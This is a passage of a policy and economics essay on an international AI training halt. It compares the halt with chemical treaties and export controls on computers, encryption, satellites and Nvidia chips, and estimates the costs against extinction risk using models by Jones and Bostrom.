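Honest intentions are also less reassuring in AI than in the chemical industry. A factory that makes thiodiglycol for ink won't make mustard agent by accident, but a developer that trains a model to write software may discover that it is also good at breaking into computers. A halt meant to prevent dangerous abilities that nobody intended therefore has to limit training whatever its purpose, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty bans nuclear explosives even for digging canals.

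Verification is another difficulty. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note that arms inspectors have relied on physical measurements. Under the 1987 missile treaty, for example, inspectors used neutron readings to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz argue that there is no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes from AI before they happen, because methods for examining a model's inner workings are too immature to give evidence that all experts would accept.

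This objection applies more strongly to a rule about purposes or abilities than to a cap on training compute, which inspectors can check by counting chips. A halt could therefore use thresholds, as the chemical treaty and MIRI's draft do, without adopting the treaty's test of purpose.

The purpose test is better suited to the use of models that already exist. Governments could agree that using any AI model to attack a hospital's computers is unlawful, whether or not the model is on a list. As with chlorine, though, a ban on misuse lets people keep the means to do harm and often takes effect only after someone has done it.

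Unlike AI companies under a halt, chemical companies could go on improving their products. They could invent molecules, build larger plants and sell more every year. In 2023, member states shipped about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals to one another, according to the OPCW. Most producers did not have to give up any income, so they bargained mainly over what inspectors might reveal.

Even when it comes to inspections, AI developers may resemble the drug companies more than chemical producers, because a rival who copied their training methods or a finished model could use them almost immediately. Managed access would do little to protect a developer if inspectors had to read its code.

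The ban on trade with nonmembers would be easier to copy. Members of an AI agreement could refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that stayed out, so staying out would also reduce civilian income. American chemical producers responded to this kind of pressure when only about 1% of their exports was at stake, but they didn't have to give up any important product to keep those customers. An AI company would have to weigh the chips it could buy if its country joined against the larger models it could no longer train on them.

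## Whether export controls hold as the civilian market grows

The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on trade with nonmembers cuts companies off from very few customers. Export controls leave companies free to sell at home but can cut them off from many more customers abroad, and companies have to keep turning those customers away as the goods become faster, cheaper and more common. If commercial pressure weakens limits over time, the effect should be visible in export controls.

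### Lists, licences and suppliers

A government first lists the goods and technologies it wants to control. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls*, the American list of dual-use items had about 2,500 entries in 2000. Many entries include a technical threshold, such as a computer's speed, above which an exporter needs a licence. Officials then consider the buyer, the destination and the intended use. They may refuse the licence, attach conditions to it, or visit the buyer after delivery.

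*Export Controls* (1998), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, notes that an inspector on one of these visits could confirm where a computer was but not how its owner used it. China did not allow such visits until 1998.

Refusing a sale also achieves little if another country supplies the same thing. Supplier states have therefore coordinated their controls through several groups.

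| Group | What it covers | How far it ties its members |
|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1949–94 | Goods for the Soviet bloc | Members could block one another's sales |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, since 1974 | Nuclear and related goods | Shared guidelines, but each state decides on licences |
| Australia Group, since 1985 | Chemical and biological goods | Informal commitments, but each state decides |
| Wassenaar Arrangement, since 1996 | Conventional arms and dual-use goods | Voluntary lists and reports, but each state decides |

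CoCom, the Coordinating Committee of the United States and its allies, was the strictest multilateral export-control regime. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006) describes how its members kept a common list of controlled goods, consulted often and could block a member's export. CoCom broke up after the Cold War, partly because its members could not agree on which countries to control. Under its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, members report certain export refusals within 60 days, but another member may then sell the same product to the refused buyer.

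The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, and the Australia Group ask members to consult one another before approving an export that another member has refused, but neither group can overrule a national decision.

### What the controls cost in 1985

In January 1987 a National Academy of Sciences panel, chaired by the former Air Force chief Lew Allen, estimated that the United States had lost $9.3 billion in sales and 188,000 jobs in 1985 because of these controls, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reports that the panel also concluded that the controls had not significantly improved national security and were damaging relations with allies. The panel wanted to end the Defense Department's "de facto veto" over technology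 sales.

Richard Perle, whose Pentagon office oversaw the controls, denounced the report and its authors. His colleague Stephen Bryen said that weaker controls would "hand the Soviets direct access to our technology", the Los Angeles Times reported. *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* (Lichenstein 1987) cited recently revealed leaks of technology to the Soviet Union through America's allies. In the best-known case of that year, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine had sold Soviet shipyards machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. The sale was worth only about $17 million, so a company can earn very little from a sale compared with the military harm it causes.

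The panel's estimate covers only short-term losses of revenue and related jobs. It could be too high, because workers who lose one job often find another, or too low, because a customer who turns to a foreign supplier may never come back. The estimated $9.3 billion was only about 0.2% of American economic output that year. CoCom lasted seven years after the estimate, and the collapse of the Soviet bloc did far more to end it than complaints from American exporters.

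### How the computer threshold rose

American officials measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). After President Bill Clinton took office in 1993, they repeatedly raised the speed above which exports needed a licence. The table's thresholds from 1995 onward are for a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. Most close allies could buy without a licence.

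| Announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Ordinary technology at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Limit at start of 1993 | 12.5 | A common machine with an Intel 486 chip: about 12.5 |
| August 1993 | 67 | New Pentium and Alpha chips: up to 200 |
| September 1993 | 500 | The same chips |
| October 1995 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for civilians | Standard chips at about an eighth of their speed in February 2000 |
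| July 1999 | 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian | A Pentium III desktop: about 1,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 military, 20,000 civilian | Standard chips eight times faster than when the 1995 decision took effect |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for both | Standard chips sixteen times faster |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Single chips above 5,000 expected by late 2000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | One Itanium server chip: 6,500; a popular server with 32 processors: 190,000 |

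The 1993 figures come from Washington Monthly, and most of the later ones come from government fact sheets and from McLoughlin and Fergusson. McLoughlin and Fergusson also report that the threshold in a separate definition of a high-performance computer rose from 195 MTOPS in 1992 to 1,500 in 1994.

The threshold rose about 15,000-fold in nine years, or nearly fourteen doublings. A single Itanium chip was 520 times as fast as the 486 machine, which is nine doublings. The comparison is rough, because the Itanium was a server chip and the controlled countries changed, but it suggests that faster chips explain most of the increase and leave about five doublings unexplained. The limit went from the speed of one ordinary computer at the start of 1993 to that of about 29 Itanium chips working together by 2002.

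Some of those five doublings also had a technical cause, since companies had begun selling servers with many processors. The rest reflect what officials were willing to allow.

### Why governments raised it

The White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (1999) called computers of up to 6,500 MTOPS "uncontrollable" because they would be so widely available, and said security agencies had found no definitive level of computing power at which computers become militarily useful. The White House repeated both arguments in *Export Controls on Computers* (February 2000). By that August, it had also given up separate limits for civilian and military buyers, because the components for upgrading a small machine were by then on sale worldwide.

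In July 1999 ordinary machines were about to overtake the military limit of 2,000 MTOPS. Clinton's chief of staff, John Podesta, told reporters that a laptop would pass it by the autumn, according to a briefing from the export office, BXA. The civilian limit of 7,000 was more than five times the speed of a Pentium III desktop, although business machines with several processors could reach it sooner than desktops. The New York Times (1999) reported that the computer industry had proposed the new civilian limit of 12,300 because it feared losing billions of dollars in sales to China. Sales pressure therefore seems to explain more of the civilian increase than the military one.

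The industry had lobbied for months, and leading Republicans had also urged a Democratic president to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*. The Pentagon accepted the increase but refused to let the threshold rise automatically with computer speeds. Its refusal made little practical difference, because the government raised the threshold three more times in the next 18 months.

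Foreign supply was a weaker reason for loosening the controls than officials claimed. Clinton (1999), in *Statement on Export Controls on High-Performance Computers and Semiconductors*, said that European, Japanese and Asian companies could make machines that would soon exceed his limits. But when GAO examined the previous increase in the limits, it found that subsidiaries of American companies dominated the overseas market and had to follow American rules. Two of three Japanese competitors said they had sold nothing to the restricted countries. GAO testified that American manufacturers reported losing no sales there to foreign competitors. Officials had relied heavily on a Stanford study's unsupported claim that the machines were uncontrollable.

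GAO was more sympathetic to the technical argument two years later. Its *Export Controls* (2000) reports that people had linked uncontrolled computers into clusters reaching about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. An Indian research centre had built a cluster. Scientists at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, said that clusters were harder to run than to build, so the controls may still have slowed some buyers. But officials could no longer expect the controls to keep that much computing power from a determined country.

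There was also pressure to tighten the controls. After the 1995 relaxation, exporters illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary paid an $8.5 million fine. In 1997 Congress required companies to give notice before selling machines above 2,000 MTOPS to the restricted countries. In 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing those rules.

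By then the controls no longer covered much. The government issued 395 computer export licences in the 1995 fiscal year and 42 in 1997. In 2000, when exporters had to give notice of more sales, it approved 247 licences worth $259.6 million and denied five applications worth $2.9 million. By 2005 it was approving 13 a year. IT World Canada reported that the 2002 increase was based on the claim that other countries would sell large systems if America didn't. In the title of its 2002 report *Export Controls*, GAO called for "More Thorough Analysis" to justify such changes.

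Commercial interest also changed what officials meant by security. William Reinsch, who ran the export office, told Washington Monthly that the Pentagon needed the computer industry more than the industry needed the Pentagon, and that companies had to export to stay healthy. On this view, which suits an industry that wants to sell more, lost sales weaken the military as well as the economy. That makes it hard to separate the military value a state gives up from the civilian value.

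### Encryption gave way, and satellites did not

Encryption software scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. American law treated it as a munition until 1996, and companies could generally export only products with short 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys, few enough that in January 1997 a graduate student in Berkeley used a network of workstations to find the right one in three and a half hours.

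Foreign customers therefore had good reason to avoid American export versions, and foreign companies sold stronger software that anyone could download. According to a Washington Monthly article that strongly favours looser controls, the Clinton administration removed most restrictions on common encryption software in January 2000. Even the National Security Agency, the American eavesdropping agency, agreed that the controls no longer made sense.

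Sales pressure, technical progress and foreign supply all worked against the controls, so we can't tell from this case how much each mattered. Foreign supply probably mattered more than it did for computers, because anyone could copy the software almost for free. The government still resisted for years because it valued its ability to read other countries' messages.

After allegations that two American companies had helped China improve its rockets, Congress tightened export controls on commercial satellites. It moved their licensing from the Commerce Department to the State Department, which licenses weapons exports. The change took effect in March 1999. The Satellite Industry Association told Washington Monthly that American companies' share of the world market had since dropped from 75% to 42%. The association said foreign manufacturers were avoiding American partners because the finished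 satellite might need an American weapons licence.

The association had an interest in blaming the new rules, and a few large orders can change satellite market shares in a single year. But the complaint makes sense, because European companies could offer similar satellites without American parts. China's space programme also kept advancing. Congress still kept the stricter system for well over a decade, and when the government returned control of most commercial satellite exports to the Commerce Department in 2014, it did not reopen sales to China. A legislature that feels strongly about security can evidently keep a control in place despite an industry's losses.

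### Thresholds for AI chips

Unlike the computers of the 1990s, the most powerful AI chips are not ordinary consumer goods. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell them to China. It scored each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it worked with. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

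Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had a product called the A100 that could perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

312 × 16 = 4,992

Nvidia's A100 chip exchanged data at 600 gigabytes a second, so it needed a licence for export to China. Nvidia then offered China the A800, which calculated just as fast but did not need a licence because it exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second.

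In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the data-exchange test, which brought the A800 under the export controls, and added a test for smaller chips with a lot of computing power for their size. Nvidia designed the H20 to pass the new rules. The H20 calculated much more slowly, but its fast memory made it good at running trained models.

| Chip | Score | Treatment for sales to China |
|---|---|---|
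| A100 | 4,992 | Licence needed from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | Free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | Free until April 2025 |
| H200 | About 15,800 | Licences considered case by case from January 2026 |

The redesigned chips show how commercial interest can weaken a threshold without changing it. Nvidia obeyed the rules and looked for the most valuable product they allowed. The 2022 rule made this easy because it required a licence only for chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia had to change only one feature.

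The United States acted alone at first. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the advanced equipment for producing chips, added their own restrictions in 2023, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech*. No international regime explicitly covered the chips themselves.

### From refusing sales to taking a share

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the "diffusion rule". It would have capped AI chip exports to most of the world, partly to stop chips reaching China through other countries. Nvidia campaigned against the rule, and the Trump administration withdrew it in May, just before companies had to comply.

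The same administration had tightened the China controls a month earlier by requiring licences for the H20 chip, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mainly for stock it could no longer sell. In July the government said it would grant licences after all. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from selling the H20 in China, but Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying it.

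Trump went further in December 2025 and said he would allow sales of the H200, whose performance score is more than three times the 2023 threshold. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions in the rule that followed in January. Sales to China could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, and outside laboratories had to test the chips in the United States. The chips are made in Taiwan, and the government also collected a 25% tariff when they entered the United States. The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the chips were sent through the United States and taxed as imports.

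These payments give the government a financial interest in approving sales that it is supposed to judge on security grounds. If Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200s and the tariff applied to the full price, the government would collect $600 million. That is small relative to the federal budget, but an official who refuses a licence now gives up public revenue.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China would help their Chinese competitors. In 2025 he called the controls a failure, saying Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the H200 decision on similar grounds, saying it would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Diplomacy may also have mattered, since Trump announced the decision after meeting the Chinese president,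 Xi Jinping.

Checks on buyers were weak. Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips* describes a New York Times investigation of New Matrix, an approved buyer whose registered office had no staff or equipment. The company's owners had ties to an investment firm under American restrictions.

### Why few chips arrived

American approval led to few deliveries at first. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026; also covered in Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

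By then Beijing was restricting the trade more than Washington was. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent were receiving their first deliveries. Each company had American permission for up to about 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China. Chinese officials wanted companies to buy domestic chips instead. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reported that by November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

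On 17 November Colette Kress, who had become Nvidia's interim chief executive a week earlier, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter that ended in October. If those sales had included all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, the average price would have been only $4,000, far below that of an H200, so most of that stock can't have been part of them. Kress didn't explain why shipments had stopped.

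The day before, the Trump administration had tightened the rules on Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* says the government would limit sales to foreign data centres that planned to give these companies remote access. The investment bank Jefferies expected the change to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Kress replied that it would not affect total revenue, because other customers were already waiting for the chips.

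Kress's answer matters because a growing civilian market usually makes a control more expensive. But a company loses little by turning away one group of customers if demand elsewhere exceeds what it can produce. Nvidia may have lobbied for access to China more to stop a future competitor from growing than to increase the next quarter's sales.

### What moved each limit

| Case | Technical progress | Foreign supply | Sales pressure | Outcome |
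|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | Strong | Weak in GAO's 1998 review | Strong, especially in 1999 | Threshold rose repeatedly |
| Encryption | Strong | Strong | Strong | Most controls ended in 2000 |
| Satellites | Little sign | Strong, from Europe | Strong | Stricter licensing lasted until 2014 |
| AI chips | Moderate | Growing in China | Strong | Relaxed for the H200, then partly tightened |

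Technical progress only partly explains the case for allowing H200 exports to China. In 2026 the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's best chip, so American officials could no longer call it the frontier, but it was still too powerful to call an ordinary consumer product. The case for allowing the exports depended more on keeping Chinese customers and influencing what China built. This makes the H200 better evidence of commercial pressure than the earlier controls on computers, where a fixed limit would eventually have covered laptops.

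The controls may have increased the foreign supply of chips. Chinese chipmakers gained customers who could no longer rely on Nvidia, and Beijing gained a reason to support those chipmakers. Huang could be right about this even if the controls also slowed China's AI companies for several years. But selling more chips might not have removed Beijing's wish for independence from American chips, since Beijing kept limiting imports after Washington allowed them.

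### When the seller has to stop too

A training halt would cost the selling country much more than an export control does. When the United States restricts chip sales to China, Nvidia can sell the chips to American AI companies, which may benefit from a weaker competitor. Under a halt, those companies would give up their next models. Industry would therefore probably oppose a halt more strongly than the history of export controls suggests.

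Foreign supply would matter less if all the main suppliers joined. Members could also make the limit harder to relax by letting each member veto an increase, much as CoCom's members could block one another's sales. In 1993, by contrast, the United States loosened its supercomputer controls without Japan's agreement, and Japan could only protest and keep a lower threshold of its own.

Technical progress would make the limit harder to maintain even if every country joined. Suppose a training run at the limit costs $10 million and the price of computing halves every two years. After ten years the same run would cost about $312,500, so many more companies could afford to exceed the limit and would have a reason to want it raised. In 1999 officials could respond to similar pressure by allowing exports of faster computers, because they thought the risk was tolerable. Raising the limit under a halt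 would permit the training that countries had agreed to stop. MIRI's draft would restrict research on better chips, which could slow the fall in price.

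## How much a halt would forgo, and who would lose it

People often misjudge what a halt would cost because they mix up what AI companies earn, what they spend on data centres, what AI adds to national output, and what investors think the companies are worth.

### Revenue, spending and productivity

The most reliable revenue figures come from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in November before selling shares to the public. US rules require auditors to check the annual accounts in such a filing, but not the quarterly ones. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from people who know what it told investors.

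| Figure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Annual accounts, which auditors must check |
| Anthropic's revenue, July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | Company filing, normally unaudited |
| Anthropic's operating loss, same quarter | $0.6 billion | Company filing, normally unaudited |
| OpenAI's revenue, same quarter | $10 billion | An unnamed person |
| OpenAI's operating loss, same quarter | $10.9 billion | An unnamed source |
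| Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, 2027 | Over $1 trillion | Forecast |

Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) report Anthropic's figures. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), a Bloomberg story, gives OpenAI's revenue. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss, summarising a report by The Information. The spending forecast is from NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk*.

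At their third-quarter rate, OpenAI and Anthropic would bring in about $108 billion in revenue a year, equal to 0.35% of America's $31 trillion output. The comparison is rough because the companies calculate revenue differently and some of their customers are abroad. Their growth is uneven. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, after rising more than 140% in the second. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's sales rate had not risen for two months.

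Evidence of a wider productivity gain is still scarce. *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a note of 24 October by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who found "zero financial payoff" from AI for large American companies outside technology. He also saw no effect in the San Francisco Fed's measure of productivity, which adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. *AI and the global economy* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, calls the productivity gain potentially large but uncertain and uneven.

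### Four kinds of value

Income from existing models is the easiest kind of value to measure. The $108 billion is what customers pay two developers. It excludes any value customers get from the models beyond that price. A halt that left existing models running would preserve this income.

More companies could also use today's models, or use them for more tasks. Anthropic says its existing customers' spending has risen about ninefold, but it's impossible to tell from its accounts how much of that came from wider use rather than better models. Slok thinks mainstream companies don't need the latest model and won't pay for it. If he is right, most of them would lose little in the first years of a halt.

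The gain from better future models makes up most of C, the forgone civilian value. Nobody can observe that gain, so any estimate of it depends on assumptions about growth.

Share prices reflect the profits that investors expect from existing and future models, so adding a fall in share prices to the lost income would count the same money twice. According to NDTV, the S&P 500 index of large American companies has gained nearly $33 trillion since late 2022, mostly from companies tied to AI. Share values can fall while customers keep using the same products. For example, *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed some of its finances. A fall in share prices can still do damage if shareholders spend less or companies can't repay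 their debts.

### Whether AI supplies half of American growth

The claim that AI supplies half of American growth comes from Bloomberg Economics, which estimated from official data that AI investment probably accounted for half of the roughly 2% growth over the year to September 2026. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026) reports other economists' estimates for 2025, which range from 92% of growth to none. Joseph Briggs and his colleagues at Goldman Sachs said that AI investment made "basically zero" difference to growth that year.

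They disagree mainly about imports. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts only what a country produces itself, and about three-quarters of the cost of an AI data centre is computer equipment, much of it from Asia. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre and imports all $7.5 billion of the equipment, the project adds $2.5 billion to American GDP.

People can also underestimate AI's contribution to growth by looking only at imports of AI equipment. Statisticians subtract these imports when calculating GDP but also count the equipment as investment, so the two entries largely cancel out, as the economist Menzie Chinn shows in Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026). Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) makes this mistake when it cites an estimate that the imports subtracted 1.5 percentage points from American growth in the third quarter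 and concludes that AI is holding the economy back. In *AI now a key driver of growth* (July 2026), Shearing, chief economist at the consultancy Capital Economics, credited AI with about a third of American growth over the previous year.

Even an accurate figure for AI's share of growth wouldn't measure what a halt would cost. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, objects to subtracting data centres from GDP while assuming that nothing else changes. The people and money now used to build them would otherwise be put to other uses.

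There is some evidence that AI is crowding out other industries. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* says that businesses in several regions can't find construction workers, and that spending on buildings other than data centres has fallen since early 2025. Asianet Newsable reports that Slok told clients AI was drawing capital, electricity and workers away from other industries. Builders could move from data centres to houses fairly easily, but high interest rates are holding back housing too, so the adjustment could take years.

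### What a pullback would do

EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) reports two analyses that Capital Economics published in November 2026. In a note of 9 November, Stephen Brown argued that a retreat in AI investment was unlikely to cause a recession if demand for AI services held up, because data centres take a long time to build, much of their equipment is imported, and technology companies have hired few extra people. Shearing separately estimated that a pullback would reduce American growth by about 0.3 percentage points, or $93 billion in a $31 trillion economy.

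Falling share prices could do more harm. In a note of 26 October, Jan Hatzius, Goldman's chief economist, estimated that shareholders' gains from AI had added 0.4 percentage points to the growth of consumer spending over the past year. Chinn cites research suggesting that Americans spend about 2.7 cents more for each extra dollar of share wealth. The research firm TS Lombard thinks a crash could destroy as much as $20 trillion, according to World Journal's *AI支出泡沫一旦破滅 台韓恐受重傷*. At 2.7 cents per dollar, consumers would cut spending by $540 billion, or 1.7% of GDP, though TS Lombard expects only a mild contraction. Fortune (2025) describes an older, harsher scenario from Oxford Economics, in which a technology downturn cuts American growth to 0.8% in 2026.

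All of these estimates concern investors losing confidence in AI, not governments halting training. A halt that left existing models running might meet Brown's condition, since customers would still want AI services. But it could make investors abandon many projects at once. Slok estimates, according to Asianet Newsable, that AI investment has been growing by 0.85% of GDP a year and could fall just as fast.

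Some of this investment would disappear even without a halt. Hatzius expects the boost to growth to peak in late 2026 or early 2027, and Capital Economics expects AI investment to fall in 2028. C therefore includes only the additional loss that a halt would cause.

### A three-year halt

Suppose the United States joins a three-year halt that leaves existing models running. Its economy starts at $31 trillion and grows by 2% a year as companies make more use of those models. If it would otherwise have grown at rate g, the output lost, in trillions of dollars, is

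31 × [(1 + g) + (1 + g)² + (1 + g)³ − 1.02 − 1.02² − 1.02³]

*From AI boom to economic bust*, a sceptical Korea Times article by an Oxford researcher, provides the basis for a low estimate. It calculates that doubling productivity in manufacturing, law and banking would raise total output by only 20%. Spread over 20 years, that gain would add about 0.9 percentage points to annual growth. If roughly half of the gain needs models better than today's, a halt would reduce annual growth from 2.5% to 2%.

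The high case uses growth of 10% a year, the lower end of the 10–15% range Amodei has predicted, because he has a commercial interest in high expectations.

| Growth without a halt | Output lost over three years | Loss per American | Share of output lost | Gap in the third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $0.96 trillion | $2,800 | 1% | $0.5 trillion |
| 10% | $16.1 trillion | $47,000 | 14% | $8.4 trillion |

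The loss therefore varies about seventeenfold depending on the growth assumption. If growth resumed at 10% from the lower level after the halt, output would stay about 20% below the path it would otherwise have followed, unless developers made up some of the lost progress. In the low case, the lasting gap would be 1.5%.

### Trading growth against catastrophe

A government that expects the high case would need a strong reason to halt. The economist Charles Jones has worked out how strong. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a planner who decides how many years, T, to keep using AI. Each year, consumption grows at rate g, but there is also a probability δ that AI kills everyone. The planner maximises

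e^(−δT) × u(c), where c = c₀e^(gT)

The first factor is the chance of surviving, and u(c) is how much people value a year of life at consumption c. Another year of AI brings extra consumption worth g × c × u′(c), but risks losing δ × u(c). The planner should stop when the two are equal:

u(c) / [c × u′(c)] = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of consumption. It rises as people grow richer, because each extra dollar matters less while staying alive matters as much as before. It rises faster when γ, the rate at which extra income loses value, is higher. When γ is 1, every doubling of income brings the same benefit, and when γ is above 1, each doubling brings less than the one before.

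In Jones's main example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. A year of life is initially worth six years' consumption, and the planner halts AI when that value reaches ten years' consumption.

| γ | Years of AI before stopping | Consumption by then | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
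| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

With γ at 2, even infinite wealth would raise the value of a year of life only from 6 to 7 on Jones's scale, so the planner would never accept a one-off risk above one in seven. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), using a different model, similarly finds that when γ is above 1, the planner tolerates very little risk however fast AI makes the economy grow.

The rule also implies that, if a year of life is worth six years' consumption, stopping today is justified when the annual risk exceeds one-sixth of the growth that AI adds. In the high case, AI adds eight percentage points of growth, so the threshold is 1.3% a year. In the low case, it adds half a point, and the threshold is 0.08%, or about one in 1,200. The rule therefore justifies stopping at a much smaller risk for someone who expects little growth from AI.

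Jones's conclusion changes if AI also lengthens lives. As people gain more of each, extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra income, so the planner accepts more risk to get them.

The planner in Jones's model gives up AI's growth permanently, whereas a three-year halt only postpones it. But the halt achieves little if it only postpones the danger too, so H depends on whether researchers make AI safer in the meantime. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, a forum post written for non-economists, adds a pause to Jones's model. Its author later found an error in the code, and a pause is optimal in some cases in the corrected version.

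The simple model also assumes that life without AI progress is safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that dangerous technologies already exist. Growth can help the world invent protections sooner, and richer societies are willing to pay more for safety. They find that total risk is usually lowest when growth is above zero, and that the safest rate may be high.

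The 2024 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* adds that faster progress leaves less time at each dangerous stage. For example, a stage with a 1% annual risk carries a total risk of 9.6% if it lasts ten years, but 4.9% if it lasts five. This is a good argument against stopping all growth, but a weaker one against an AI halt. The earlier version considers speeding up every sector together, while a halt would stop one dangerous technology and let medicine and safety research continue.

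Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people alive today, all of whom will eventually die without a major medical advance. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. In his simplest model, people can expect about 40 more years of life without superintelligence and about 1,400 if they survive its launch, so launching it would raise life expectancy at any risk of death below 97%. He doesn't treat such a high risk as acceptable. He adds models that allow for safety progress and for additional years of life being worth less, and in many of these the best course is to reach advanced AI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

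Nick Bostrom's reasoning in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* can be applied to a three-year halt. About 60 million people die each year, so if superintelligence would otherwise have arrived by the start of the halt and saved them all, the halt would lead to 180 million deaths, or 2.2% of the world's population. Even on these assumptions, which favour the case against a halt, it would save lives overall if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 2.2 percentage points. Bostrom acknowledges that he leaves out the aim of minimising existential risk, which would give weight to future generations. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls this kind of case for speeding up AI development abhorrent in present circumstances.

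### Nuclear power, chemicals and AI

Nuclear electricity would have been worth about $560 million in 1965, or 0.03% of a world economy of about $2 trillion, though governments expected nuclear power to grow enormously. This estimate assumes that the 7.1 gigawatts of capacity ran 60% of the time, producing about 37 billion kilowatt-hours, and values each at 1.5 cents, roughly what Americans then paid. In 1997, the American chemical industry exported $60 billion of products, equal to about 0.7% of US output, and sold even more at home.

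| | Nuclear power, 1965 | Chemicals, 1990s | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of output | 0.03% of world output | Exports alone were 0.7% of US output | Two developers' sales equal 0.35% of US output; four companies' planned investment exceeds 3% |
| Ownership | Reactors in nine countries; American plants did about 96% of enrichment work | Thousands of sites in dozens of countries | A few developers and cloud companies, supplied mainly by Nvidia |
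| Substitutes | Coal, oil, gas and hydroelectricity | Few for the whole industry, but many for individual chemicals | Today's models, for those a halt would stop |
| Civilian products lost | Nuclear explosives for digging and mining | Very few | The next generation of models |

AI stands out because of how much is being invested in it, and because a halt would block the products that developers are spending most to create. The industry's size alone doesn't make AI a harder case, since the chemical industry was much larger than AI developers are today.

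Concentrated ownership also makes resistance more likely. Few people would organise against a $1 trillion loss spread across every American, which is about $2,900 each, but a handful of companies facing the same total loss would.

### Companies and countries with the most to lose

Anthropic has promised to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing. That is more than 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, so the company needs either rapid growth or easier terms from its suppliers. OpenAI lost more than it earned in the quarter. A halt would spare both companies the cost of larger training runs, and it might make Anthropic profitable, since Anthropic is already close to breaking even. But neither company could then easily justify a valuation of more than $1 trillion.

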